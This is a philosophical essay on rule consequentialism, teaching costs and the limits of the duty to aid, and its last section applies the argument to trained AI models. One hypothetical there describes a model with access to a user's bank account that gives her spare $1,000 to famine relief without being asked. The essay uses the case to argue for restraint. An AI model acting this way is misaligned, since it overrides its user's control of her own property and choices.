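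Rule D shows why averaging makes such a difference. Under Hooker's fixed rate, the conditions in which few people help had a probability of one in a thousand. Suppose such conditions hold at a tenth of the rates Ridge averages. Rule D then gains 50 units on average instead of 0.5, and would be better than Hooker's rule even if its teaching costs were 40 units higher. People's resistance to sacrifice is the same in both calculations, but it could plausibly keep the duty moderate only under the fixed rate.

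Hooker and Fletcher object that one extreme value could distort the average. They also object that Ridge's theory is too hard to apply, because comparing just three codes at every whole-percentage acceptance rate would take over 300 calculations. But Hooker's own comparisons also involve a great deal of guesswork, so the difference in difficulty is one of degree. Ridge also needn't do every calculation if he can see that one code is better at almost every rate.

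Hooker and Fletcher also consider two repairs on Ridge's behalf. He could ignore rates of acceptance that no society could reach, or give less weight to rates found only in worlds very different from ours. They argue that neither repair would fully remove the distortion, and that the second would also make the theory more demanding about aid. They think that very few people in our world may accept strong rules about aid. If so, the theory would give the most weight to low rates of acceptance, where a demanding rule does the most good.

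Hooker and Fletcher reject the resulting rule of aid because they find it intuitively too demanding, but that intuition is not an independent reason to compare codes at a rate of 90%. A different rate might lead to a very different duty, so they are choosing the rate partly because they are confident that the duty is moderate.

### Where the level comes from

Mulgan doubts that a more careful estimate of the cost of teaching could settle the level, because the cost depends on how far ahead one looks. If each generation brought up the next to be a little more altruistic whenever the gain was worth the cost, then after many generations people might be far more altruistic than anyone could teach children to be today. Mulgan asks whether this eventual level would be higher than the most that morality can reasonably demand, or the most that people brought up in our society could manage, or even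 what act consequentialism demands of us now. He does not claim to know, but he argues that Hooker doesn't know either, and so can't promise that his theory will be moderate.

Looking only a generation or two ahead also leaves open who does the teaching and which institutions stay as they are. If the theory is limited to what our present schools and families could teach, it will be hard to use it to criticize them. Better schools and families, though, might be able to teach a much more demanding morality.

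Hooker can answer part of this, because on his view each generation of babies starts out about as selfish as the last. But schools, customs and parents' example can improve, and they affect how hard it is to teach a rule. His comparison also assumes that nearly all adults accept the code, so he needs to know how hard it would be to teach a strict rule of aid in a society where giving a great deal was normal. The difficulty of teaching it today may be a poor guide to that.

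There may not be a single best level. In *One False Virtue of Rule Consequentialism, and One New Vice* (1996), Mulgan argues that rule consequentialism is no less demanding in practice than act consequentialism, and that it relies on an undefended assumption that the best society is one where everyone follows the same rules. In his thesis, he illustrates the second point with a benevolent dictator who sets up three colleges. One trains politicians to weigh costs and benefits impartially, one trains ruthless soldiers, and one brings up everyone else to care mainly about the people they know. If each group does its job well, the society may be better than any where all three have the same moral character.

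Something similar could be true of giving. Some children are naturally generous, and it might be best to bring them up to give away most of what they earn while asking little of other children. Hooker could reply that a common code can still assign different duties to different people, as existing codes do for parents and doctors. Mulgan allows that people with different characters might share the same rules, but doubts that this would last if their characters led them to behave very differently. In any case, a code that demanded more from people who found it easier to give would not set the same limit for everyone.

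The costs and benefits are both so uncertain that a wide range of limits may tie for best. Hooker's tie-breaker will then usually favor a limit near the bottom of the range, since conventional morality requires rather little. The resulting duty is moderate, but its level within that range depends on convention.

The cost of teaching is still a good reason to think that the ideal code would not require complete impartiality, at least in a society where most people give and the worst needs have been met. It is a much weaker reason to limit the duty to significant sacrifice in our own world, where a few hundred dollars may still save a life and most people who could give that much do not. Hooker's method allows him to adopt that limit because it fits our convictions, but if he adopts it for that reason, the fit is not evidence for his theory.

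## Whether the difficulty of teaching a rule is the right reason for a limit

Suppose Hooker is right that the ideal code allows the woman with $1,000 to spare to buy her sofa once she has given enough. To conclude that buying it is morally permissible, he still needs his fifth premise, that morality requires exactly what the ideal code requires. On this view, the difficulty of teaching millions of children helps determine the rule of aid, and that rule determines what she owes. It isn't obvious why the difficulty of teaching children should excuse an adult from giving, or whether she would owe more if children were easier to teach.

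### Generations that are easier to teach

Arneson's *Sophisticated rule consequentialism* (2005) calls Hooker's defense of the theory sustained and powerful but raises several objections. One, according to *Hooker’s Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* (2009), is to Hooker's attempt to include a rule about preventing disasters. Another concerns the words "each new generation" in Hooker's principle. Hooker and Fletcher cite Arneson's discussion, and Hooker's reply of the same year, when they exclude generations whose nature has been changed by technology.

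The earlier invented figures show why Hooker needs this exclusion. Rules requiring people to give away 10% and 50% of their income had benefits of 60 and 100, and cost 12 and 70 to teach, so the 10% rule was better by 48 to 30. If a technology cut all teaching costs to a fifth after three more generations like ours, the 50% rule would be better for the next 97 generations, by 86 to 57.6. It would also be better as a single code for all hundred generations, because it would gain about 2,755 units in the later generations and lose only 54 in the first three. People now alive would then owe half their income because their remote descendants would find it easy to learn to give.

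Hooker has a good reason to avoid this result, because a code should suit the people who have to learn it. The same reason would apply if technology made later generations more selfish, since their selfishness should not lower what we owe. So the restriction is more than a way of keeping the duty small. Hooker also did not invent it to answer Arneson. *Hooker’s Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* reproduces a footnote from *Ideal Code, Real World* in which Hooker asks readers to assume that new generations are not genetically changed. If they were, he adds, "the codes that are best will probably be different." He evidently accepts that altered people would have their own code, which could demand more of them than ours does of us.

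Hooker also excludes generations for whom demanding codes have simply become much easier to internalize, and this exclusion is harder to defend. He would leave a society out of the comparison just because it had discovered a much better way to bring up ordinary children. But the cost of teaching is part of what he is trying to weigh, so he can't ignore low costs without an explanation. He also sets aside only developments that lower the cost. He could say that a code should suit the teaching methods of its time as well as the pupils. But then our present schools and customs would help determine the ideal code, and he ignored the cost of converting prejudiced adults partly to keep local history from having that kind of influence.

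### Choosing more generous children

DeGrazia (2015), in *Ethical Reflections on Genetic Enhancement with the Aim of Enlarging Altruism*, describes a change that tests these exclusions. He thinks most people do little for strangers partly because they lack the motivation and partly because they can't vividly imagine the needs of people they have never met. He considers genes that would strengthen either capacity, and three ways to use them. Parents could have several embryos tested and choose one with these genes. Doctors could modify an embryo, or the egg or sperm before conception. An adult could agree to have her own genes modified, if that ever worked.

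DeGrazia thinks none of this would be wrong in itself if it were safe, effective and available to everyone who wanted it, but he doesn't know whether it would be wise. Scientists have no clear idea which genes they would need, the research would compete with more urgent spending on health care, and traditional moral education might be enough with better leadership and more creativity.

He also denies that these enhancements would change human nature. The genes he has in mind already exist in the population, and the enhancements would produce more people like the most altruistic people we know. He compares this to the swimmer Michael Phelps setting another world record. Phelps would surpass human nature only if he did something like breathing underwater, and even then human nature would change only if most people could do it.

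If DeGrazia is right, the exclusion of people with a different nature doesn't cover these children. Hooker's older wording might, because the population would have a different mix of genes, although choosing among embryos changes nobody's genes. Only the exclusion of generations who are easier to teach clearly covers them, and Hooker has trouble justifying that exclusion.

Hooker's reasoning probably leads to a larger duty for the children themselves. With the invented figures, the 50% rule becomes better than the 10% rule once teaching costs fall by about a third. The real effect is less certain, because a person who feels strangers' suffering strongly may be easy to teach but also more distressed by suffering she can't prevent. DeGrazia considers this risk but doubts that very altruistic people are worse off on balance, since they also get satisfaction from helping.

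The duty might not grow for a long time, however, if only some parents chose such children. If 60% did, teachers would still have to persuade three-quarters of the other children to reach 90% of the generation, and those children would be as hard to teach as children are now. The cost of teaching a strict rule could therefore stay high, and the more generous majority would have the same moderate duty as everyone else.

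This result may seem strange, but Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, thinks Hooker already faces it. People now alive differ greatly in empathy and generosity. Jenkins asks why these differences don't justify different codes now, if a change in psychology can justify a new code for future people. Hooker answers that morality should be "a collective, shared code," and he calls having one code for an enlightened elite and another for everyone else "paternalistic duplicity." Jenkins replies that people dislike this idea because they imagine the elite excusing themselves. A code for people who are unusually willing to make sacrifices would ask more of them, and their example might improve everyone else. He thinks Hooker should let codes vary both between generations and within them, or not at all.

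Hooker can distinguish contemporaries from future generations. Only people who live together have to trust, teach and blame one another, and it helps if they do so by the same rules. Jenkins rightly points out that our actions can affect even distant generations, but we don't share a practice of praise and blame with them. This gives Hooker a reason to treat contemporaries alike and makes the restriction on future generations look less arbitrary. The case for a common limit then rests on the advantages of common rules as well as the cost of teaching them.

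### Easy to teach, hard to bear

A more generous child is easier to teach than an ordinary one, and she probably minds less when she gives things up. Many people would accept that she owes more if giving up a holiday hardly bothers her, because her sacrifice is smaller.

The cost of teaching a rule can be separated from the cost of following it. Suppose a harmless pill lets children internalize any rule in an afternoon, without effort or distress, but leaves their other wishes and attachments unchanged. A woman brought up this way to give away half her salary would feel bound to do so, and would miss her home and her evenings with friends as much as anyone. Her compliance costs would be the same as an ordinary woman's, and only the internalization cost would be gone. On Hooker's theory, the limit based on that cost would no longer apply, and she would have to keep giving for as long as the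 code's other costs and benefits favored it. But someone who thinks an ordinary woman may keep part of her salary because of what she would lose by giving it away has the same reason to think this woman may.

Hooker could object that the example is unrealistic. A strict conscience would cause someone with strong attachments guilt and inner conflict for the rest of her life, and he counts these among the costs of a code. Real people who find it hard to learn to give usually also find it hard to give. This is a fair reply about what the best code would be, but it does not explain why the limit should depend on how hard the rule is to learn, when the giver's loss seems to be the better reason.

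### Fifteen minutes on the lawn

Sauchelli makes a more general objection, aimed at both Hooker and Mulgan. He imagines someone who spends fifteen minutes of her spare time counting the blades of grass in her lawn when she could have helped her local community. Nobody loses much by this, and helping would not have been a significant sacrifice for her. Suppose a teaching-based theory permits her to count the grass because teaching people not to would cost too much overall. Sauchelli finds this explanation unconvincing because, even if it is hard to teach people to give up such pastimes, that doesn't seem to be what makes them permissible. The difficulty might be due to circumstances unrelated to what people ought to be free to do.

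The example is also a problem for the simplest alternative, that people may refuse to help when it would require too great a sacrifice. The woman counting grass would lose almost nothing by helping for fifteen minutes. If she may still count the grass, perhaps that is because she has already helped a good deal, because she will help on another day, or because some of her time is her own.

Hooker can use the first two of these reasons. His rule concerns sacrifice over a whole life, so he can say that she may spend the time on her lawn because she is doing enough for others. He would mention the cost of teaching only if someone asked why the code doesn't demand more. *Criterial vs Ground-level Moral Explanations* (2015) distinguishes two ways to explain why it is wrong to kick Joe in the shins for no reason. The criterial explanation is that the kick has the property shared by all and only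 wrong acts, which for Hooker is being forbidden by the ideal code. A ground-level explanation is that the kick hurt Joe. The two explanations don't compete, and Hooker never has to say that people should think about moral education when deciding whether to kick someone.

This answers part of Sauchelli's objection, but the two cases are not quite alike. The ideal code forbids kicking because kicks hurt, so Joe's pain explains the rule as well as the verdict in his case. The permission to count grass would work the same way only if something about her life explained why the code allows her this time. That could be so if people resist rules that take away their time because they value having time of their own. The difficulty of teaching such a rule would then reflect something that plausibly matters.

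The difficulty of teaching a rule looks like a bad reason for a limit when it comes only from some oddity in how children learn. Suppose the burden of teaching children not to mock people who stammer slightly outweighed the harm of the mockery. Hooker's ideal code would then allow the mockery. He could reply that children learn a general rule against hurting people, and that an exception for people who stammer would complicate it. He is probably right about the real world. But few people would agree that the mockery is permissible if the burden did outweigh the harm.

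### Which parts of human nature count

To repair the argument, Sauchelli suggests that the difficulty of learning a rule may matter when, and because, the rule goes against human nature. Hooker already speaks of natural inclinations, and Sauchelli makes this more precise with an account by the philosopher Edouard Machery. On this account, human nature consists of the traits that people tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Some people may lack these traits, and other animals may share them. Examples include walking on two legs, speaking and being startled by unexpected noises. Sauchelli thinks that self-preservation, some partiality, and limits on patience and concentration are probably also part of human nature.

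On this view, making parents neglect their children or cutting people off from all shared activities would always count against a rule. A quirk in how children learn about stammering would not count in the same way. Sauchelli defends the proposal on the ground that a moral theory should not require what the people it applies to cannot do. That principle would exclude a duty to love every stranger like one's own child, if nobody is capable of it. It gives less reason to reject a duty to give away half one's income, which some people manage and many others could. Hooker's limit falls somewhere among things people can do but find hard.

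One of two problems Sauchelli himself raises is why a particular person's duties should depend on what is typical of the species. The average person's reluctance seems a poor excuse for a far more generous woman to do less. He considers fitting the rules to each individual's capacities. This would make the code very complicated, but he thinks it would be better if the aim is to maximize well-being. Hooker would then lose the single shared code he wants, and generous people would no longer have a moderate limit on their duty to help.

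The other problem is that some people are naturally violent, and a code that would otherwise be the best might rank lower because teaching them to control themselves takes great effort. Sauchelli denies that a code should rank higher merely because it asks less of violent people. So the theory needs some way of choosing which natural dispositions should count.

Hooker could answer that he doesn't have to choose. Teaching self-control is a real cost, but violence does so much harm that a rule against it is worth the effort. And if a tenth of children were too aggressive to learn the rule at a reasonable cost, they could be part of the 10% he doesn't expect to accept the code. This gives the right verdict about violence in all likely cases. But it still treats an aggressive person's resistance as a reason for leniency, which the suffering of victims happens to outweigh. Hooker would have to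 treat partiality in the same way, so how much it counts against the needs of the very poor would also depend on the size of the teaching costs.

Hooker has been less neutral about prejudice, refusing to count the pain of giving up racist or sexist attitudes. Jenkins gives two reasons for this refusal: such attitudes deserve no respect, and satisfying a preference about how other people should live is not plausibly part of anyone's own well-being. If Hooker may ignore some resistance because of the attitudes behind it, a critic can ask whether a child's selfishness deserves more respect. DeGrazia calls limited altruism a common moral shortcoming, and says one could even think of treatment for it as a kind of therapy.

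Some reasons for resisting a duty to give deserve more respect than others. Love for one's children, loyalty to friends and absorption in some piece of work are all forms of partiality, and most people think a good life includes them. They don't think the same of envy or the wish to own more than one's neighbors. A rule of aid that was hard to teach because it damaged love and friendship would be objectionable in a way that a rule people resisted out of greed would not. Hooker can say that losing love makes people much worse off, while losing greed may do them good, so his calculation will usually treat the two differently. But his argument then depends more on the value of what people would lose and less on the difficulty of teaching them.

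### A code that people can live by

Another defense of the premise begins with what a moral code is for. People use one to bring up children, to settle what they may expect of each other, and to decide when to feel guilty or blame someone. In a passage that Jenkins quotes from Hooker, the philosopher Bernard Gert says that morality should be taught to everyone and that everyone should be urged to follow it. People must be able to learn and live by a code with this role, so facts about them belong in its justification.

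In law, the cost of running a system of rules can affect what an individual may do. A government might leave small gifts between friends or relatives untaxed because collecting the tax would cost more than it raised. Someone who then keeps all of a $50 gift from her uncle does nothing illegal, even though she could easily afford the tax. She is permitted to keep it all because of what it would cost to administer the tax for everyone, and this explanation is easy to understand.

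If morality is a similar system, the cost of teaching a rule could justify a moral permission in much the same way. That cost would also bear on blame, and Hooker ties wrongness to blame. Blaming the woman for keeping part of her salary means holding her to a standard that others should have learned too. If a society could teach people to meet that standard only by making most of them miserable, it seems unreasonable to demand it of her.

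No tax on gifts exists until a government creates one. Many people believe that morality is different, and that a starving person's need gives the woman a reason to help no matter which moral code anyone adopts, so they will not accept the comparison with tax. For them, the difficulty of teaching a rule is a reason to be careful about what we demand and whom we blame. An act consequentialist can agree and still hold that the woman acts wrongly when she buys the sofa. Jenkins adds that a single morality could apply to everyone without everyone having to learn the same rules.

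The defense is also weaker for a person who could easily do more. The woman might read a book about famine and find that she could give away twice as much without much regret. She could do so without anyone having to teach 90% of the world to follow her example. She can still see herself as one member of a community with shared rules and decide that she has done what they require. But those rules are limited by the burden that teaching them would place on other people, in a society that doesn't exist, and she might reasonably wonder what that burden has to do with her.

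### A permission to live one's own life

The rival explanation is that people have a basic permission to favor their own lives. The woman may keep some of her salary because it is her life. This permission doesn't depend on teaching costs, so she would have it even if everyone could become a saint by taking a pill. It also explains why she may count blades of grass even though helping would be a small sacrifice. This explanation seems closer to what people would say if someone challenged them.

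It may just restate the conviction it should explain. The size of the sacrifice can't support the permission, for the reason Joe and Sally's case showed. Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* considers a version of the complaint that adds up what a person gives over a lifetime, which is close to Hooker's limit. Sobel finds that this version also gives more weight to the costs a theory requires than to those it lets others suffer. One would also have to add up what people lose over their lifetimes when nobody has to help them.

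He also notes, following Shelly Kagan and Liam Murphy, that ordinary morality can be extremely demanding. Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even if she will die without it, and hardly anyone complains that this asks too much of her. So the permission not to help others can't rest on the size of the cost alone. Kagan made a similar objection to Scheffler's proposal to let people give their own interests extra weight. That extra weight would allow people to harm others for their own benefit, as well as to leave them unaided, unless a separate principle forbade the harm.

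Hooker has an advantage over a defender of the basic permission, who has to accept the difference between harming and not helping as a starting point or find some other argument for it. When Hooker compares codes, Sally's life and Joe's kidney both count, and neither counts for less because of who has the duty. He can explain why the ideal code forbids stealing kidneys, since nobody would be safe if people could take one another's organs when they needed them. He can also explain why the code might not require people to donate their kidneys, if a conscience that strict would be very costly to instil.

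How serious this is depends on how much an unexplained conviction can prove. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that consequentialists who accuse their critics of begging the question also rely on an undefended assumption, about the use of intuitions, when they answer the demandingness objection. Its examples include Hooker's defense of rule consequentialism. Hooker already accepts confident convictions as evidence, so he can't dismiss the belief that people may live their own lives just because nobody has derived it from something else. He has to show that his explanation is better, and Sally would have reason to doubt it, because Joe could give her a kidney tomorrow without anyone reforming the education of children.

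The two explanations can be combined. People may have a basic permission to favor their own lives, and the cost of teaching may help a society decide how large a duty to help should accompany it. Teaching costs would then have to justify only the choice among limits that are already reasonable, not the whole limit. This would be a serious concession for Hooker, who wanted to derive the permission from the comparison of codes.

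## Which premises carry over to trained AI systems

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, get their dispositions from training instead of an ordinary upbringing. They already exist, unlike a pill that lets children internalize any rule in an afternoon. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. They then train it further, for example by rating its answers, until it responds to people as the developers intend. The dispositions it acquires affect whom it helps and how far it goes to help them. Hooker's premises are about human beings, so applying them to a language model means extrapolating, perhaps to conclusions he would reject.

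Some writers have applied consequentialism to AI without considering teaching costs, which for a machine would be whatever it takes to give it one moral disposition instead of another. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, describes a rule utilitarian test on which an act is impermissible if it falls under a rule whose bad consequences outweigh its good ones over all the cases the rule covers. This resembles the early compliance test, which gave no reason for Hooker's limit on aid. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is closer to act consequentialism. It argues that a future general AI would plausibly pursue goals, maximize and treat everyone impartially, and that consequentialism suits machines because it works like an algorithm.

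### The human code or a separate one

Hooker's principle covers everyone in each new generation, except generations whose nature has been changed by technology. A language model isn't part of any human generation, but a rule consequentialist could still hold it to the human code, or use Hooker's method to work out a code for models.

One clear advantage of holding AI models to the human code is that people would know what to expect from them, because the models would follow the same rules people do. Hooker wants a single code for people who live together partly for this kind of reason, and models already work among people. But the human limit on aid comes from the difficulty of teaching children. It was already hard to explain why that difficulty should excuse an unusually generous woman from giving more, and it seems even less relevant to a machine that was never a child.

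A separate code requires a version of the theory that allows more than one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Kahn and Dale Miller have developed versions that let rules vary between small groups, or even between individuals. Jenkins defines a theory of this type in his dissertation, where an act is wrong for an agent if it breaks the code that applies to her under the best overall arrangement of codes. Jenkins later argues in *Rule Consequentialism and Moral Relativism* (2016) that several codes could be expected to produce more well-being than one.

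Under this definition, the code for models and the code for people depend on each other. Suppose models could give poor people good legal and medical advice at almost no cost. Requiring people to spend evenings giving the same advice would then do less good, and under the best arrangement they might owe money or company instead. A strict code for models could therefore reduce what people owe, but it could also increase it, for instance by making it easy to find out which gifts do the most good.

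Jenkins expects strong resistance to separate moral codes for different nations or races, and thinks psychological differences may be among the less objectionable grounds for having separate codes. The differences between people and language models are largely psychological, so anyone who accepts separate codes at all has a fairly good case for having one for people and another for language models.

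Mulgan (2009), in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, gives a deeper reason for doing so. He had earlier attacked rule consequentialism but was now developing it. He explains each feature of the theory as a departure from an act-consequentialist ideal, made because human beings are finite and fallible. In his view, the cost of teaching a code matters because it measures how well the code fits human beings and their situation. The theory's verdicts therefore apply only to "creatures like us," in situations broadly like ours.

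Mulgan says we can perhaps imagine "perfect utilitarian calculating machines." The best code for them would be the act-consequentialist one, which gives no weight to who benefits. He uses these machines only as a contrast with people, and says the theory need not cover other imaginary creatures.

Today's language models get facts wrong and misjudge situations, so they share our fallibility, though not always in the same respects. But the limit on aid depends on people being able to care strongly about only a few others and having only one life, and models may not share this finitude. If Mulgan's explanation is right, a code for models should keep the departures that guard against error and drop those that only make allowance for limited sympathy. Mulgan doesn't draw this conclusion, but it gives a way to go through Hooker's premises.

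### Who would be bound by it

Hooker's fifth premise, that the ideal code determines what morality requires, assumes an agent who can do wrong. A language model may not be such an agent. Hooker ties wrongness to blame, and it is unclear what blaming a model would mean, since it may be incapable of guilt. But comparing codes would still be useful, because developers have to decide which dispositions to train and can be blamed for deciding badly.

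In one respect, the comparison suits developers better than it suits the woman with $1,000. She had to ask what rule would be best if 90% of people accepted it, even though most people around her don't accept it. A developer who trains a disposition into a model really is choosing for a large population, because every copy of the model will have it.

The teaching method also differs. Mulgan assumes that families, teachers and the wider culture pass on a moral code, and he explicitly excludes centrally coordinated mass indoctrination. He asks why anyone would care what would happen if a code became human morality "as if by magic." Training a model is centrally coordinated by nature, so central coordination is the realistic assumption when comparing codes for models.

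A developer also has to account for the facts that other companies' models may follow different rules and that many people give nothing, some of which Hooker's method sets aside. The best rule to train into a model next month may therefore differ from the best rule for 90% of all models, just as the best rule in Affluent's world differed from the best rule in a world where everyone gives.

### What a model is like before its moral training

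A model that has only learned to predict text differs from the partial child in Hooker's second premise because it has no salary, bicycle or family to give up. But it isn't a blank slate. The writing it learned from is full of people who love their children more than strangers, excuse themselves from giving, or praise those who give everything, so it can continue a miser's diary or a saint's.

Suppose this learning leaves the model inclined to favor some people over others, and removing the inclination through further training would have a cost. Whether that cost counts depends on which human inclination the model's resembles. Hooker counts the cost of overcoming a child's natural partiality. But in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he leaves out the extra cost of converting adults who grew up believing that people of one religion are superior and should get priority for good jobs.

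A model that had picked up this religious prejudice from its training text would seem to be in the position of those adults. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a preference for one's own family. In people, this preference probably has deep natural roots, but all of a model's partiality is learned from text. Hooker's distinction between what is natural and what is taught therefore doesn't separate a model's family preference from its religious prejudice.

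If everything a model learns before its moral training counts as its nature, then all the costs of changing that nature matter, and a limit on aid might follow. Two models that learned from different writing might also have different ideal codes. Hooker rejected this kind of result for Michigan and Mississippi, and it is worse for AI models because a company could lower the standard for its model by training it on books that encourage selfishness.

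One could instead treat all learned partiality as an existing code and ignore the cost of removing it. Little would then make a strict rule hard to teach. Before training, a model has no inclinations to overcome, and it can't understand any rule. Teaching it language is expensive, but it costs the same whether the rule of aid is mild or strict, so this cost is no reason to prefer a milder rule.

A third approach, which seems better than either, is to count a model's first stage of learning as part of its education, since developers choose what it reads as well as how they train it afterwards. One can then compare packages of codes and teaching methods, as Timothy Miller does. The relevant cost of a strict rule would be the cost of the best way to produce a capable model that follows it, including any loss from leaving some writing out. If leaving out every selfish character made a model bad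 at understanding people, that loss would count against the package. This approach doesn't reward a company for choosing books badly, and it doesn't assume that moral training has no costs.

The psychological premise, that stricter moral rules are harder to teach, loses its original support when applied to trained AI systems. A stricter rule is harder to teach a person because it threatens more of what she wants to keep, but a model has no possessions or plans of its own to protect. Stricter rules could still be harder to train into a model, because they might conflict with other dispositions that developers want, such as honesty or doing what a user asks. Only experiments on models can show whether they are.

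It is also uncertain whether training produces internalization. On Paulson's account, learners have fully internalized a rule when they no longer need instruction. He compares a musician who has to rehearse the rules for reading notes with one who plays at sight. A model that follows a rule only when its instructions include it is like the first musician. If training has made the instruction unnecessary, the model has reached the same end point as the second musician, perhaps without first taking over the teacher's job of instructing it.

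A model may also lack the guilt and disapproval that come with a human conscience. Training could still make it help others, which accounts for most of the benefits of a strict code, without the lifetime of guilt that is one of the code's drawbacks for humans.

### One training run, many copies

The costs of teaching people morality recur with each child in every generation. But a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the available computers allow, all with the same dispositions.

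The earlier example of three rules shows how much difference this makes. Let the rules require 1%, 10% or 50% of a model's working time instead of a person's income, and keep the same invented figures. *B* is the good that one copy does by following the rule, minus what this costs everyone affected. *C* is the cost of training, and *N* is the number of copies. The value of a rule per copy is then:

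*V(d) = B(d) − C(d)/N*

| Time the rule requires | *B* | *C* | *V*, one copy | *V*, two copies | *V*, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 48 | 54 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 65 | 93 |

With one copy, the figures are the same as for a child, and the 10% rule is best. Moving from 10% to 50% adds 40 units of benefit per copy and 58 units of training cost in total. With *N* copies, the added cost is 58/*N* per copy, so the 50% rule is better when 58/*N* is less than 40, which is true for two or more copies.

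Training a model might cost far more than bringing up a child. If every figure for *C* were a million times as high, the strict rule would need about 1.45 million copies to be the better rule. But popular models serve enormous numbers of people, and the training costs recur only when a developer replaces a model, not when it adds copies.

As *N* grows, *C(d)/N* shrinks toward zero and the best rule approaches the one with the highest *B*, which need not be the strictest. If the need runs out, as it did when nearly everyone gave a tenth of their income, *B* might be 10, 60 and 55, and the 10% rule would be best for any number of copies. The need is more likely to run out with more copies, since a million would use up the easy opportunities to help sooner than one would. Hooker's third premise, that added costs at some point exceed added benefits, could therefore hold for models almost entirely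 because of falling benefits rather than teaching costs.

Dividing the cost by the number of copies is also too simple, because some losses occur in every copy. If training a model to help strangers made it less honest, every copy would be less honest, and running more copies would multiply the damage. Let *F* be the cost that developers pay once and *L* the loss in each copy. The formula becomes:

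*V(d) = B(d) − F(d)/N − L(d)*

Suppose the training cost of 70 for the 50% rule consists of 20 units of effort and 50 units of damage to other dispositions, while the costs of the two milder rules are half effort and half damage. With a very large number of copies, the effort per copy becomes negligible but the damage remains. The three rules are then worth about 9, 54 and 50, and the 10% rule is again the best.

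Trained models can be copied easily, which removes only the part of Hooker's case for a limit that rests on the effort of extra lessons. In people, lifelong distress and damaged affections were probably a larger part of the case. A model may have no distress or affections, but whether strict training would damage something else of value in every copy is an open question, and the answer matters more than the effort of training.

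The acceptance rate also means something different for copies of one model. To reach 90% of people, teachers have to win over many who are far less generous than average. Copies of one model don't differ from each other in this way, although the same model can behave differently in different conversations. Training therefore gives the disposition to nearly all the copies or to almost none. The remaining 10% would more plausibly be other developers' models, whose behavior would depend on what those developers had chosen to train.

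### What the limit measures

Hooker's fourth premise sets the limit of the duty to help at a significant total sacrifice by the agent. If a model has no welfare, so that nothing can be good or bad for it, it makes no sacrifice however long it works for others. The woman with an average salary reached her limit after 800 rescues, but such a model would be no closer to the limit after arranging 6,000 rescues than when it began.

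A model without welfare sacrifices nothing by helping, so every choice it makes resembles the case of the buttons, where there is no excuse for doing less. If the human rule of aid applied to such a model, the model would have to keep helping indefinitely.

On Jenkins's account, a trained AI system also could not do more than its duty. His example is a doctor who suspends her practice in the United States and flies to Africa to treat the victims of an epidemic. Her act goes beyond duty because it is admirable, breaks no rule, and takes more personal sacrifice or risk than the code requires. A model that advised the same patients day and night would sacrifice and risk nothing, so its help could not go beyond duty in this sense.

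Whether a model has welfare is a separate question from whether teaching it is costly. Suppose a model has welfare and finds some work unpleasant, but developers can easily train it to follow any rule without side effects. The cost of teaching then gives no reason to limit the model's sacrifice, just as it gave none for the woman who took the pill. Now suppose that a model has no welfare, but training it to follow a strict rule makes it dishonest. Developers then have a reason to teach it a milder rule, but they can't define the rule's limit in terms of sacrifice, because the model has nothing to sacrifice. They would have to use some other measure, such as computing time or how often the model offers unrequested help.

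If models have welfare, or might have it, Hooker's limit could apply to them after all. But it would be hard to say whose sacrifices to add together, because a model may be holding a million separate conversations, while a person has one body and one life. Suppose that each conversation lowers the model's welfare by 1 unit, that it has a million conversations a day, and that a loss of 10,000 units is a significant sacrifice. If all the conversations involve one agent, it reaches the limit in less than fifteen minutes and is then permitted to refuse to help anyone for as long as it exists, whereas if each involves a different agent, none comes near the limit.

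Neither result looks sensible, and Hooker's theory gives no basis for choosing between the two ways of counting. A lifetime total was a plausible measure for people because it left them room for projects and relationships. If a model could suffer, a rule against giving it work that makes it suffer would protect it more directly. Its suffering would also be one of the costs of compliance that reduce *B* when codes are compared.

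### What else could limit a model's duty to help

The duty to help can be limited even for a model that has no welfare and takes few resources to train, because *B* includes every effect that the help has on other people, and some of those effects are bad.

Nearly everything a model could use to help strangers belongs to somebody else. Suppose the woman asks a model with access to her bank account to plan her household budget, and it sends her spare $1,000 to famine relief. The model gives up nothing, but she loses the choice Hooker's code was meant to leave her. A rule against taking people's property already forbids this. Even without it, a code that let models give away their users' money would cancel the permission the human code grants those users. So the limit on human sacrifice also limits what models may do. It protects a large company much less than it protects the woman, because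 a company could donate a great deal of computing time without any person making a significant sacrifice.

Another reason for restraint is that people who calculate the consequences of every act make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that they often lack the information they need, and that getting it may take more effort than the decision is worth. As evidence of bias, Hooker observes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. A model might be under less time pressure than a person, but it could have learned a similar bias from the text it was trained on, or from a developer with something to gain.

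Copies of a model also tend to make the same errors at the same time. Suppose a million people each have a 10% chance of misjudging which charity does the most good. About 100,000 of them will be wrong, but they will probably choose different bad charities, and others can correct them. If a million copies of a model share a single 10% chance of misjudging this, the expected number of errors is again 100,000, but either all the copies are wrong or none are. If 100,000 scattered errors do 1 unit of harm and a million simultaneous ones do 50, the expected harm is 1 unit from the people and 5 from the copies.

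People also need control over their own lives, including over how others help them. Mulgan argues that, given what human beings are like, things go better when they make major decisions for themselves, and that freedom may be part of their well-being as well as a means to it. His main example is the decision whether to have children. He admits that the argument would fail for creatures who did best under coercion. But it still applies when the helper is an AI system, because it depends on the nature of the people being helped, who are still human. A model that kept steering a couple toward having a child because it predicted that the child would be happy would interfere with their freedom, even if its prediction was well founded.

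Trust is a further reason for restraint. Philosophers disagree about whether people could trust one another in a society where everyone tried to maximize the good on every occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi for the view that they could not, and Peter Singer and David Lewis for the view that they could. The pessimistic view is more plausible for an AI model that runs as many copies. If one doctor reveals a patient's secret because she thinks it will do more good, other patients can still trust their own doctors, but if one copy of a model does so, everyone who uses the model has reason to expect the same.

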